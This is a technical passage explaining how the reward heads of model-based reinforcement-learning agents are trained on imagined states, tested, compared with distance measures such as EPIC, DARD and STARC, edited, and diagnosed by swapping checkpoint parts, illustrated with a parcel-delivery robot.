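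The network learns H by comparing generated clips with real ones for appearance, depth, movement and image quality. It can therefore detect a cup that jumps into the gripper, but it isn't designed to detect when the reward model scores a realistic clip incorrectly.

On three groups of simulated robot tasks, the method had an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative and 48.7% before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group, and the best value was 0.3 for two of them and 1 for the third, where predictions deteriorated more. Their success rates for the third group are inconsistent, at 66.2% in the analysis of α and 61.6% in the main comparison. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the alternative and 27 for the original policy. These differences could be due to chance, given so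 few attempts.

### Training the head on imagined states

None of these penalties improves the reward head itself. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so by training the head on the kind of latent states it will receive during imagination. Its DreamerV3-based agent learns to find targets in mazes. Starting from a replayed situation, the world model imagines 15 steps using the actions the agent really took, without seeing further observations. An extra reward loss compares the head's prediction at each imagined step with the reward the environment gave at that step.

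```
# Imagine along recorded actions, then train only the head
state = encode(observation)
for action, reward in recorded_steps:
    state = predict_next(state, action)
    loss += reward_loss(reward_head(stop_gradient(state)), reward)
```

The usual reward loss on encoded observations continues alongside this one.

The agent also has an explicit memory of where the target is, which it updates as it moves in imagination. In the comparison below, the actor and critic could read this memory directly and the reward head could not, so the two conditions differ only in the extra loss. The figures are average returns, with a 95% interval for the difference between them.

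| Task | Without the extra loss | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Memory Maze | 19.12 | 19.69 | +0.57 (−1.55 to 2.70) |
| Large Memory Maze | 23.37 | 18.98 | −4.39 (−8.16 to −0.61) |
| MiniWorld | 18.09 | 20.83 | +2.74 (1.16 to 4.33) |

The extra loss helped on one task, hurt on another and had no clear effect on the third. Letting the head also read the memory raised the return by 5.51 in the small maze and 11.39 in the large one, with no clear effect in MiniWorld. A possible explanation is that the imagined latent state in the large maze often didn't show whether the agent had reached the target, so without the memory, the loss trained the head to guess. But Li and colleagues never gave the head the memory without the extra loss, so the results don't show whether the loss contributed to these gains.

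They also measured how much more reward the head predicted around the agent's arrival at a target than at other times. In the small maze, for remembered targets outside the agent's view, this measure rose from 0.154 to 0.587 when the head could read the memory. The head therefore responded more to arrivals, but this doesn't measure its accuracy. Both versions, with and without access to the memory, used the extra loss.

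The extra loss can reduce fidelity if the world model makes mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot tries to shelve 100 parcels and succeeds with 50, but the world model imagines 25 of those successes as misses. The extra loss then trains the head on 75 imagined misses, 25 of which have a reward of 1. The usual loss trains it on the 50 real misses, all with a reward of 0. If real and imagined misses have the same latent state and both losses have the same weight, the head's best prediction for a miss is 25/125 = 0.2. A head that correctly predicted 0 for a miss therefore becomes less accurate to compensate for the world model's errors. The stop-gradient prevents the extra loss from correcting the world model itself.

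Removing the stop-gradient would let the loss correct the world model too, but the loss would still cover only the actions in the replay data. MuZero already trains this way. It unrolls its model several steps along recorded actions, compares each predicted reward with the real one, and updates the whole model with the resulting gradient. Its predictions were still less accurate for action sequences that its policy rarely chose. Only new experience can supply the real rewards needed to train on those sequences.

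## Testing a trained head and tracing a fault

The builder can also test the head on new experience by keeping some of it out of the training data. The tests that are easiest to run use familiar situations, and later tests use situations less and less like those in the head's training.

### Testing the predictions

A builder can first test the head on real episodes that the agent never trained on. Whole episodes make a better test than scattered steps, because a step is often very similar to the ones just before and after it, which the head may have trained on. The test set should store the original observations and rewards, not latent states or smoothed rewards, so that it still works after the encoder changes. Rewarded steps need a separate score, since a head that always predicts zero can have a low overall error. Useful measures are the share of rewards the head detects, the number of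 false alarms and the average error on rewarded steps.

The same episodes can test the head on imagined states. Starting from a held-out situation, the world model imagines the next few steps using the robot's recorded actions. The builder compares the head's prediction at each step with the reward the environment gave. The builder also encodes the real observation from each step and has the head predict the same reward from that state. If only the prediction from the imagined state is wrong, the error probably comes from the world model.

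In an environment with chance events, such as a parcel that slips off the shelf half the time, an imagined rollout may be correct and still end differently from the real one. The builder can average the predictions over many imagined rollouts of each attempt, then group the attempts by their average. About half of the attempts with an average near 0.5 should earn the reward.

Recorded episodes contain few of the action sequences that the policy avoids, and MuZero's predictions were least accurate on such sequences. Testing these sequences requires a simulator that can return to a saved situation, or supervised trials with the real robot. The builder should also carry out the plans with the highest predicted reward and score them separately, since planning favours plans whose reward is overestimated.

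Another test separates the reward from the cues that usually come with it. Suppose the delivery robot's gripper always opened as a parcel landed on a shelf. The table compares a head that learned to recognise the parcel on the shelf with one that learned to recognise the open gripper.

| Scene | Environment reward | Head that recognises the parcel | Head that recognises the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
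| Gripper opens and the parcel lands on the shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gripper opens and the parcel falls to the floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed gripper pushes the parcel onto the shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Closed gripper holds the parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary test episodes contain only the top and bottom rows, where both heads are correct. The builder has to stage the other two scenes.

The builder can detect drift by repeating all these tests at saved checkpoints on the same episodes, so that any change in error must come from the agent. An error on rewarded steps that rises from 0.05 to 0.30 indicates drift, whereas an error of 0.30 at every checkpoint suggests the head never learned the reward. The test set should include places the current policy no longer visits, because the reward loss may have stopped correcting the head there.

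### Comparing whole reward functions

A low error at each step doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the head will behave well. If every true reward is 0.01 or 0, a head that predicts the negative of each reward is off by at most 0.02, yet it gives the worst policies the highest return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this kind of reversal to argue against judging a learned reward by its squared error.

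Training a new policy on the head is a more direct check, but it is slow and can also miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, and the error appears only if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

Researchers have therefore developed measures that compare two reward functions without training a policy. These measures ignore certain differences that can't change which policy is best. The most important is potential-based shaping:

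R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The next table shows shaping applied to a short delivery with γ = 0.9. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 in the aisle, 1 at the shelf, and 0 once the parcel is on the shelf and the episode ends.

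| Step | Environment reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the aisle | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Reach the shelf | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shelve the parcel | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both versions have a discounted total of 0.81. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. In an episode that never ends, discounting makes the final potential negligible, leaving only the starting state's potential, which no policy can change.

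Gleave and colleagues' measure is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function to a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping that lowers R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s) also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the effect. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

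distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much reward the best policy for one function can lose under the other. The proof requires the sample to cover the transitions those policies produce, so a small distance on familiar data doesn't guarantee much on other data.

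EPIC pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward may be arbitrarily wrong for such a transition. The environment doesn't return a reward for it, so the builder would need access to the environment's reward code to compute one. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are possible or nearly possible.

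EPIC and DARD, which both measure the distance between reward functions, were tested in a game where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One reward function matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. EPIC put its distance from the true reward at 0.64, close to the value for uncorrelated rewards, while DARD put it at 0. A policy trained on this function did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

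In a robot-arm task, a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8, while one trained on a reward learned by regression earned 82.3. With transitions from random actions, EPIC ranked the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances (0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression) barely reflect how much worse the preference-trained policy was. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD may end up comparing mostly noise where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards.

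STARC, a family of measures from Skalse and colleagues, gives two reward functions a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The distance therefore doesn't depend on how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose a pushed parcel lands on the shelf half the time. One head predicts 1 if it lands and 0 if it falls, and another predicts 0.5 either way. Pushing the parcel has the same average reward under both heads, so the STARC distance between them is zero.

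One version of STARC needs only sampled transitions and, for each reward, an estimate of one fixed policy's value. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. This version's distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, against 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, sampling error made the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance to the reversed reward was 1.71. A builder can use estimates from such a task to rank several heads, but can't judge from a single estimate whether a head is good.

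### When a distance of zero misleads

These measures suit a builder who plans to train a new actor and critic on the head's output, but they can mislead an auditor who reads that output as the reward for each step. In the delivery example, a head that learned the shaped reward would have an EPIC distance of zero from the environment reward, even though it would predict 0 for shelving a parcel and predict rewards for approaching the shelf. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that such measures can treat functions with different numerical values as equivalent.

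Training a planner only to choose an expert's moves doesn't rule out the shaped version, because shaping lowers the score of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. A reward loss penalizes the shaped version because its prediction for the parcel is wrong by 1.

Rescaling also matters when a planner combines the head with a critic that learned from the original rewards. If the head's output became ten times as large and the critic stayed the same, the right turn at the robot's junction would score 10.9 instead of 1.9. The left turn would still score 2.7, so the robot would turn right instead of left. All three measures would still give the new head a distance of zero from the old one.

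Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if episodes never end, as Gleave and colleagues assume. Otherwise, an agent may gain by prolonging them. An auditor therefore needs the raw difference between predicted and actual reward at each step, whatever the distance between the two reward functions.

### Editing the head

An editing test changes the head's output for one event and checks whether behaviour changes as expected. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step spent sorting parcels at station A and 0.9 for each step at station B. With γ = 0.99, staying at A is worth 100 and staying at B is worth 90. If the builder sets the head's output for station A to 0, the robot should move to B.

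An actor trained in imagination won't respond until it trains further with the edited head, because it doesn't use the head to choose actions.

A planner responds only in part, because the critic still holds the old reward and scores everything after the simulated steps. If the reward is constant and the planner looks k steps ahead, the head's share of the total is 1 − γᵏ:

| Steps simulated | Head's share with γ = 0.99 |
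|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 69 | 50.0% |

With five simulated steps, the edit lowers the score for station A from 100 to 95.1, which is still above 90, so the robot stays at A. The reward head's share of the score depends on the discount factor and on when rewards arrive. With γ = 0.9, the head would supply 41% of the total. If the only reward comes within the five steps, the head supplies all of it and the edit takes full effect.

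The planner can't respond properly until the critic has learned from the edited head, which can be slow. Suppose each training pass sets the critic's value for A to the edited reward of 0 plus 0.99 times its previous value. The value then falls by only 1% per pass. After six passes, A scores 89.5 and the robot switches to B, although the critic's value for A is still 94% of the original. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the old reward has stopped affecting the critic. If station B closed, the robot might go back to A.

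To find where the response fails, the builder can measure behaviour after the edit alone, after retraining the critic, and then after retraining the actor. Training a second agent from scratch on the edited reward shows what full adaptation would look like. An unedited copy should go through the same retraining, since more training could change behaviour on its own.

The edit also has to last through retraining. If the reward loss keeps running on the old replay data, it will undo the edit, so the builder must freeze the head or change the stored rewards to match. A critic like DreamerV3's also learns from replayed rewards, so it needs the changed rewards even if the head is frozen. A penalty that keeps the policy near recorded behaviour, like Dreamer 4's, can weaken the policy's response to the edit even when everything else works.

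### Tests that change the environment's reward

LoCA (Local Change Adaptation) is a similar published test that changes a reward in the environment instead of editing the head. The agent first learns a task with two goals, T1 worth 4 and T2 worth 2. The reward for T1 then drops to 1, and the agent continues training only in a small area around T1, which it can't leave. An agent that adapts should now prefer T2 from most starting points, even though it has no new experience there.

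van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested MuZero this way on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. They counted how much further training on the whole task an agent needed before it reliably chose T2, weighting each stretch of training by the agent's failure rate. MuZero's best result was 2,240 steps, better than the 7,300 for a method without a world model but short of the ideal of zero. They didn't measure its reward predictions, so either the head or the critic could have caused the delay.

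They also tested simple agents whose models predict the state and total reward several steps ahead. On a small grid, the count was 1,680 steps for one-step predictions, 24,870 for two-step and 34,770 for five-step. The longer predictions depend on what the old policy would do next, so they go out of date when the best policy changes. If a head forecasts several future rewards, this is a reason to edit and test its single-step output, though the experiment lengthened the state predictions as well as the reward predictions.

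*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) gives an example of a stale critic. Two of the paper's grid agents learned the same kind of one-step model. One updated the values of randomly chosen states and adapted to the new reward. The other updated only the value of its current state, so its values outside the area around T1 stayed out of date. This second agent mostly moved back and forth between the goals and usually earned nothing.

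Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a related agent that plans with its world model, on a robot arm with two targets, and neither agent adapted. After each phase, they plotted DreamerV2's predicted reward at every arm position, the kind of checkpoint test a builder would need. When the agent kept its old replay data, its prediction for one target, T1, stayed too high. When they cleared the data, the prediction for T1 became correct, but predictions for the other positions became badly wrong because the agent had no training examples from them.

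In a follow-up, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large store of old data predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1. A head that gave equal weight to the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1 would predict 2.5. Since this is still more than T2's reward of 2, an agent that followed its head correctly would keep going to T1, the wrong target.

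Their remedy removes old data only from the neighbourhood of new data. A separate network learns which situations are a few actions apart. When a neighbourhood is full, each new example replaces the oldest one there. For DreamerV2, they keep the old sequences but blank out the replaced rewards. This excludes those rewards from the reward loss but leaves the observations available to the other losses. With this change, the head predicted about 1 for T1 and kept its predictions elsewhere, and the agent came close to the best possible return. Both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted.

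This is good evidence that behaviour can follow a corrected head if training continues. It doesn't show how much the head contributed, because the new method also spread the training data more evenly over the arm's positions. The robot-arm task is also short, taking about 25 actions to reach a target. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of LoCA, with random rewards and changing transitions.

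### Swapping parts to find the fault

When a reward head that used to be accurate starts to fail, swapping in parts from an earlier checkpoint can help locate the fault. The builder runs the same real observations through all four combinations of earlier or current encoder and earlier or current head. The encoder here means everything that turns observations into a latent state, including any memory. A fifth test fits a new head to the current encoder, using recent rewards.

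The errors in this table are invented. They represent the average error when the robot shelves a parcel, measured on recent held-out experience.

| What went wrong | Earlier encoder, earlier head | Earlier encoder, current head | Current encoder, earlier head | Current encoder, current head | Current encoder, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training spoiled the head | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
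| The latent state shifted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The latent state lost a detail | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The environment's reward changed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If training spoiled the head, the earlier head still predicts reward correctly with the current encoder. The likely cause is an actor or planner loss that reaches the head's parameters, or faulty reward labels. The builder can compute each loss's gradient with respect to those parameters, block any that shouldn't reach them, and refit the head on correct rewards.

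If the latent state shifted, the current head still works with the earlier encoder. The critic's loss may have kept changing the encoder after the reward loss stopped, or after shelved parcels dropped out of the replay data. Fitting a new head restores accuracy. To prevent another shift, the builder can freeze the encoder or keep the reward loss running on data that include the missing situations.

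A new head won't help if the latent state has lost a detail that decides the reward. The builder can return to the earlier encoder, or retrain the current one with a stronger reward loss whose gradients reach it. Training the encoder to reconstruct observations may also help if the detail is large enough to affect the reconstruction loss.

When the environment's reward has changed, even the earlier pair fails on recent experience, though it still passes on old experience. The builder should relabel or remove the outdated rewards before refitting the head.

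As the bottom row shows, a swap can fail even when nothing is wrong. An encoder and head that train together can both change while their combined prediction stays accurate, and then neither works with the other's earlier version. This can also hide the source of a real fault, because both mixed pairs fail whichever part caused the fault. Comparing checkpoints from shortly before and after the error rose leaves less time for such changes.

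If the current head is accurate on real observations but not on the matching imagined states, the builder should train the world model on more experience of the actions involved. If the head is accurate on both and the agent still pursues a reward the head no longer predicts, the critic or the actor probably still reflects the old reward. The builder should retrain the critic on the current head's predictions, and then the actor.
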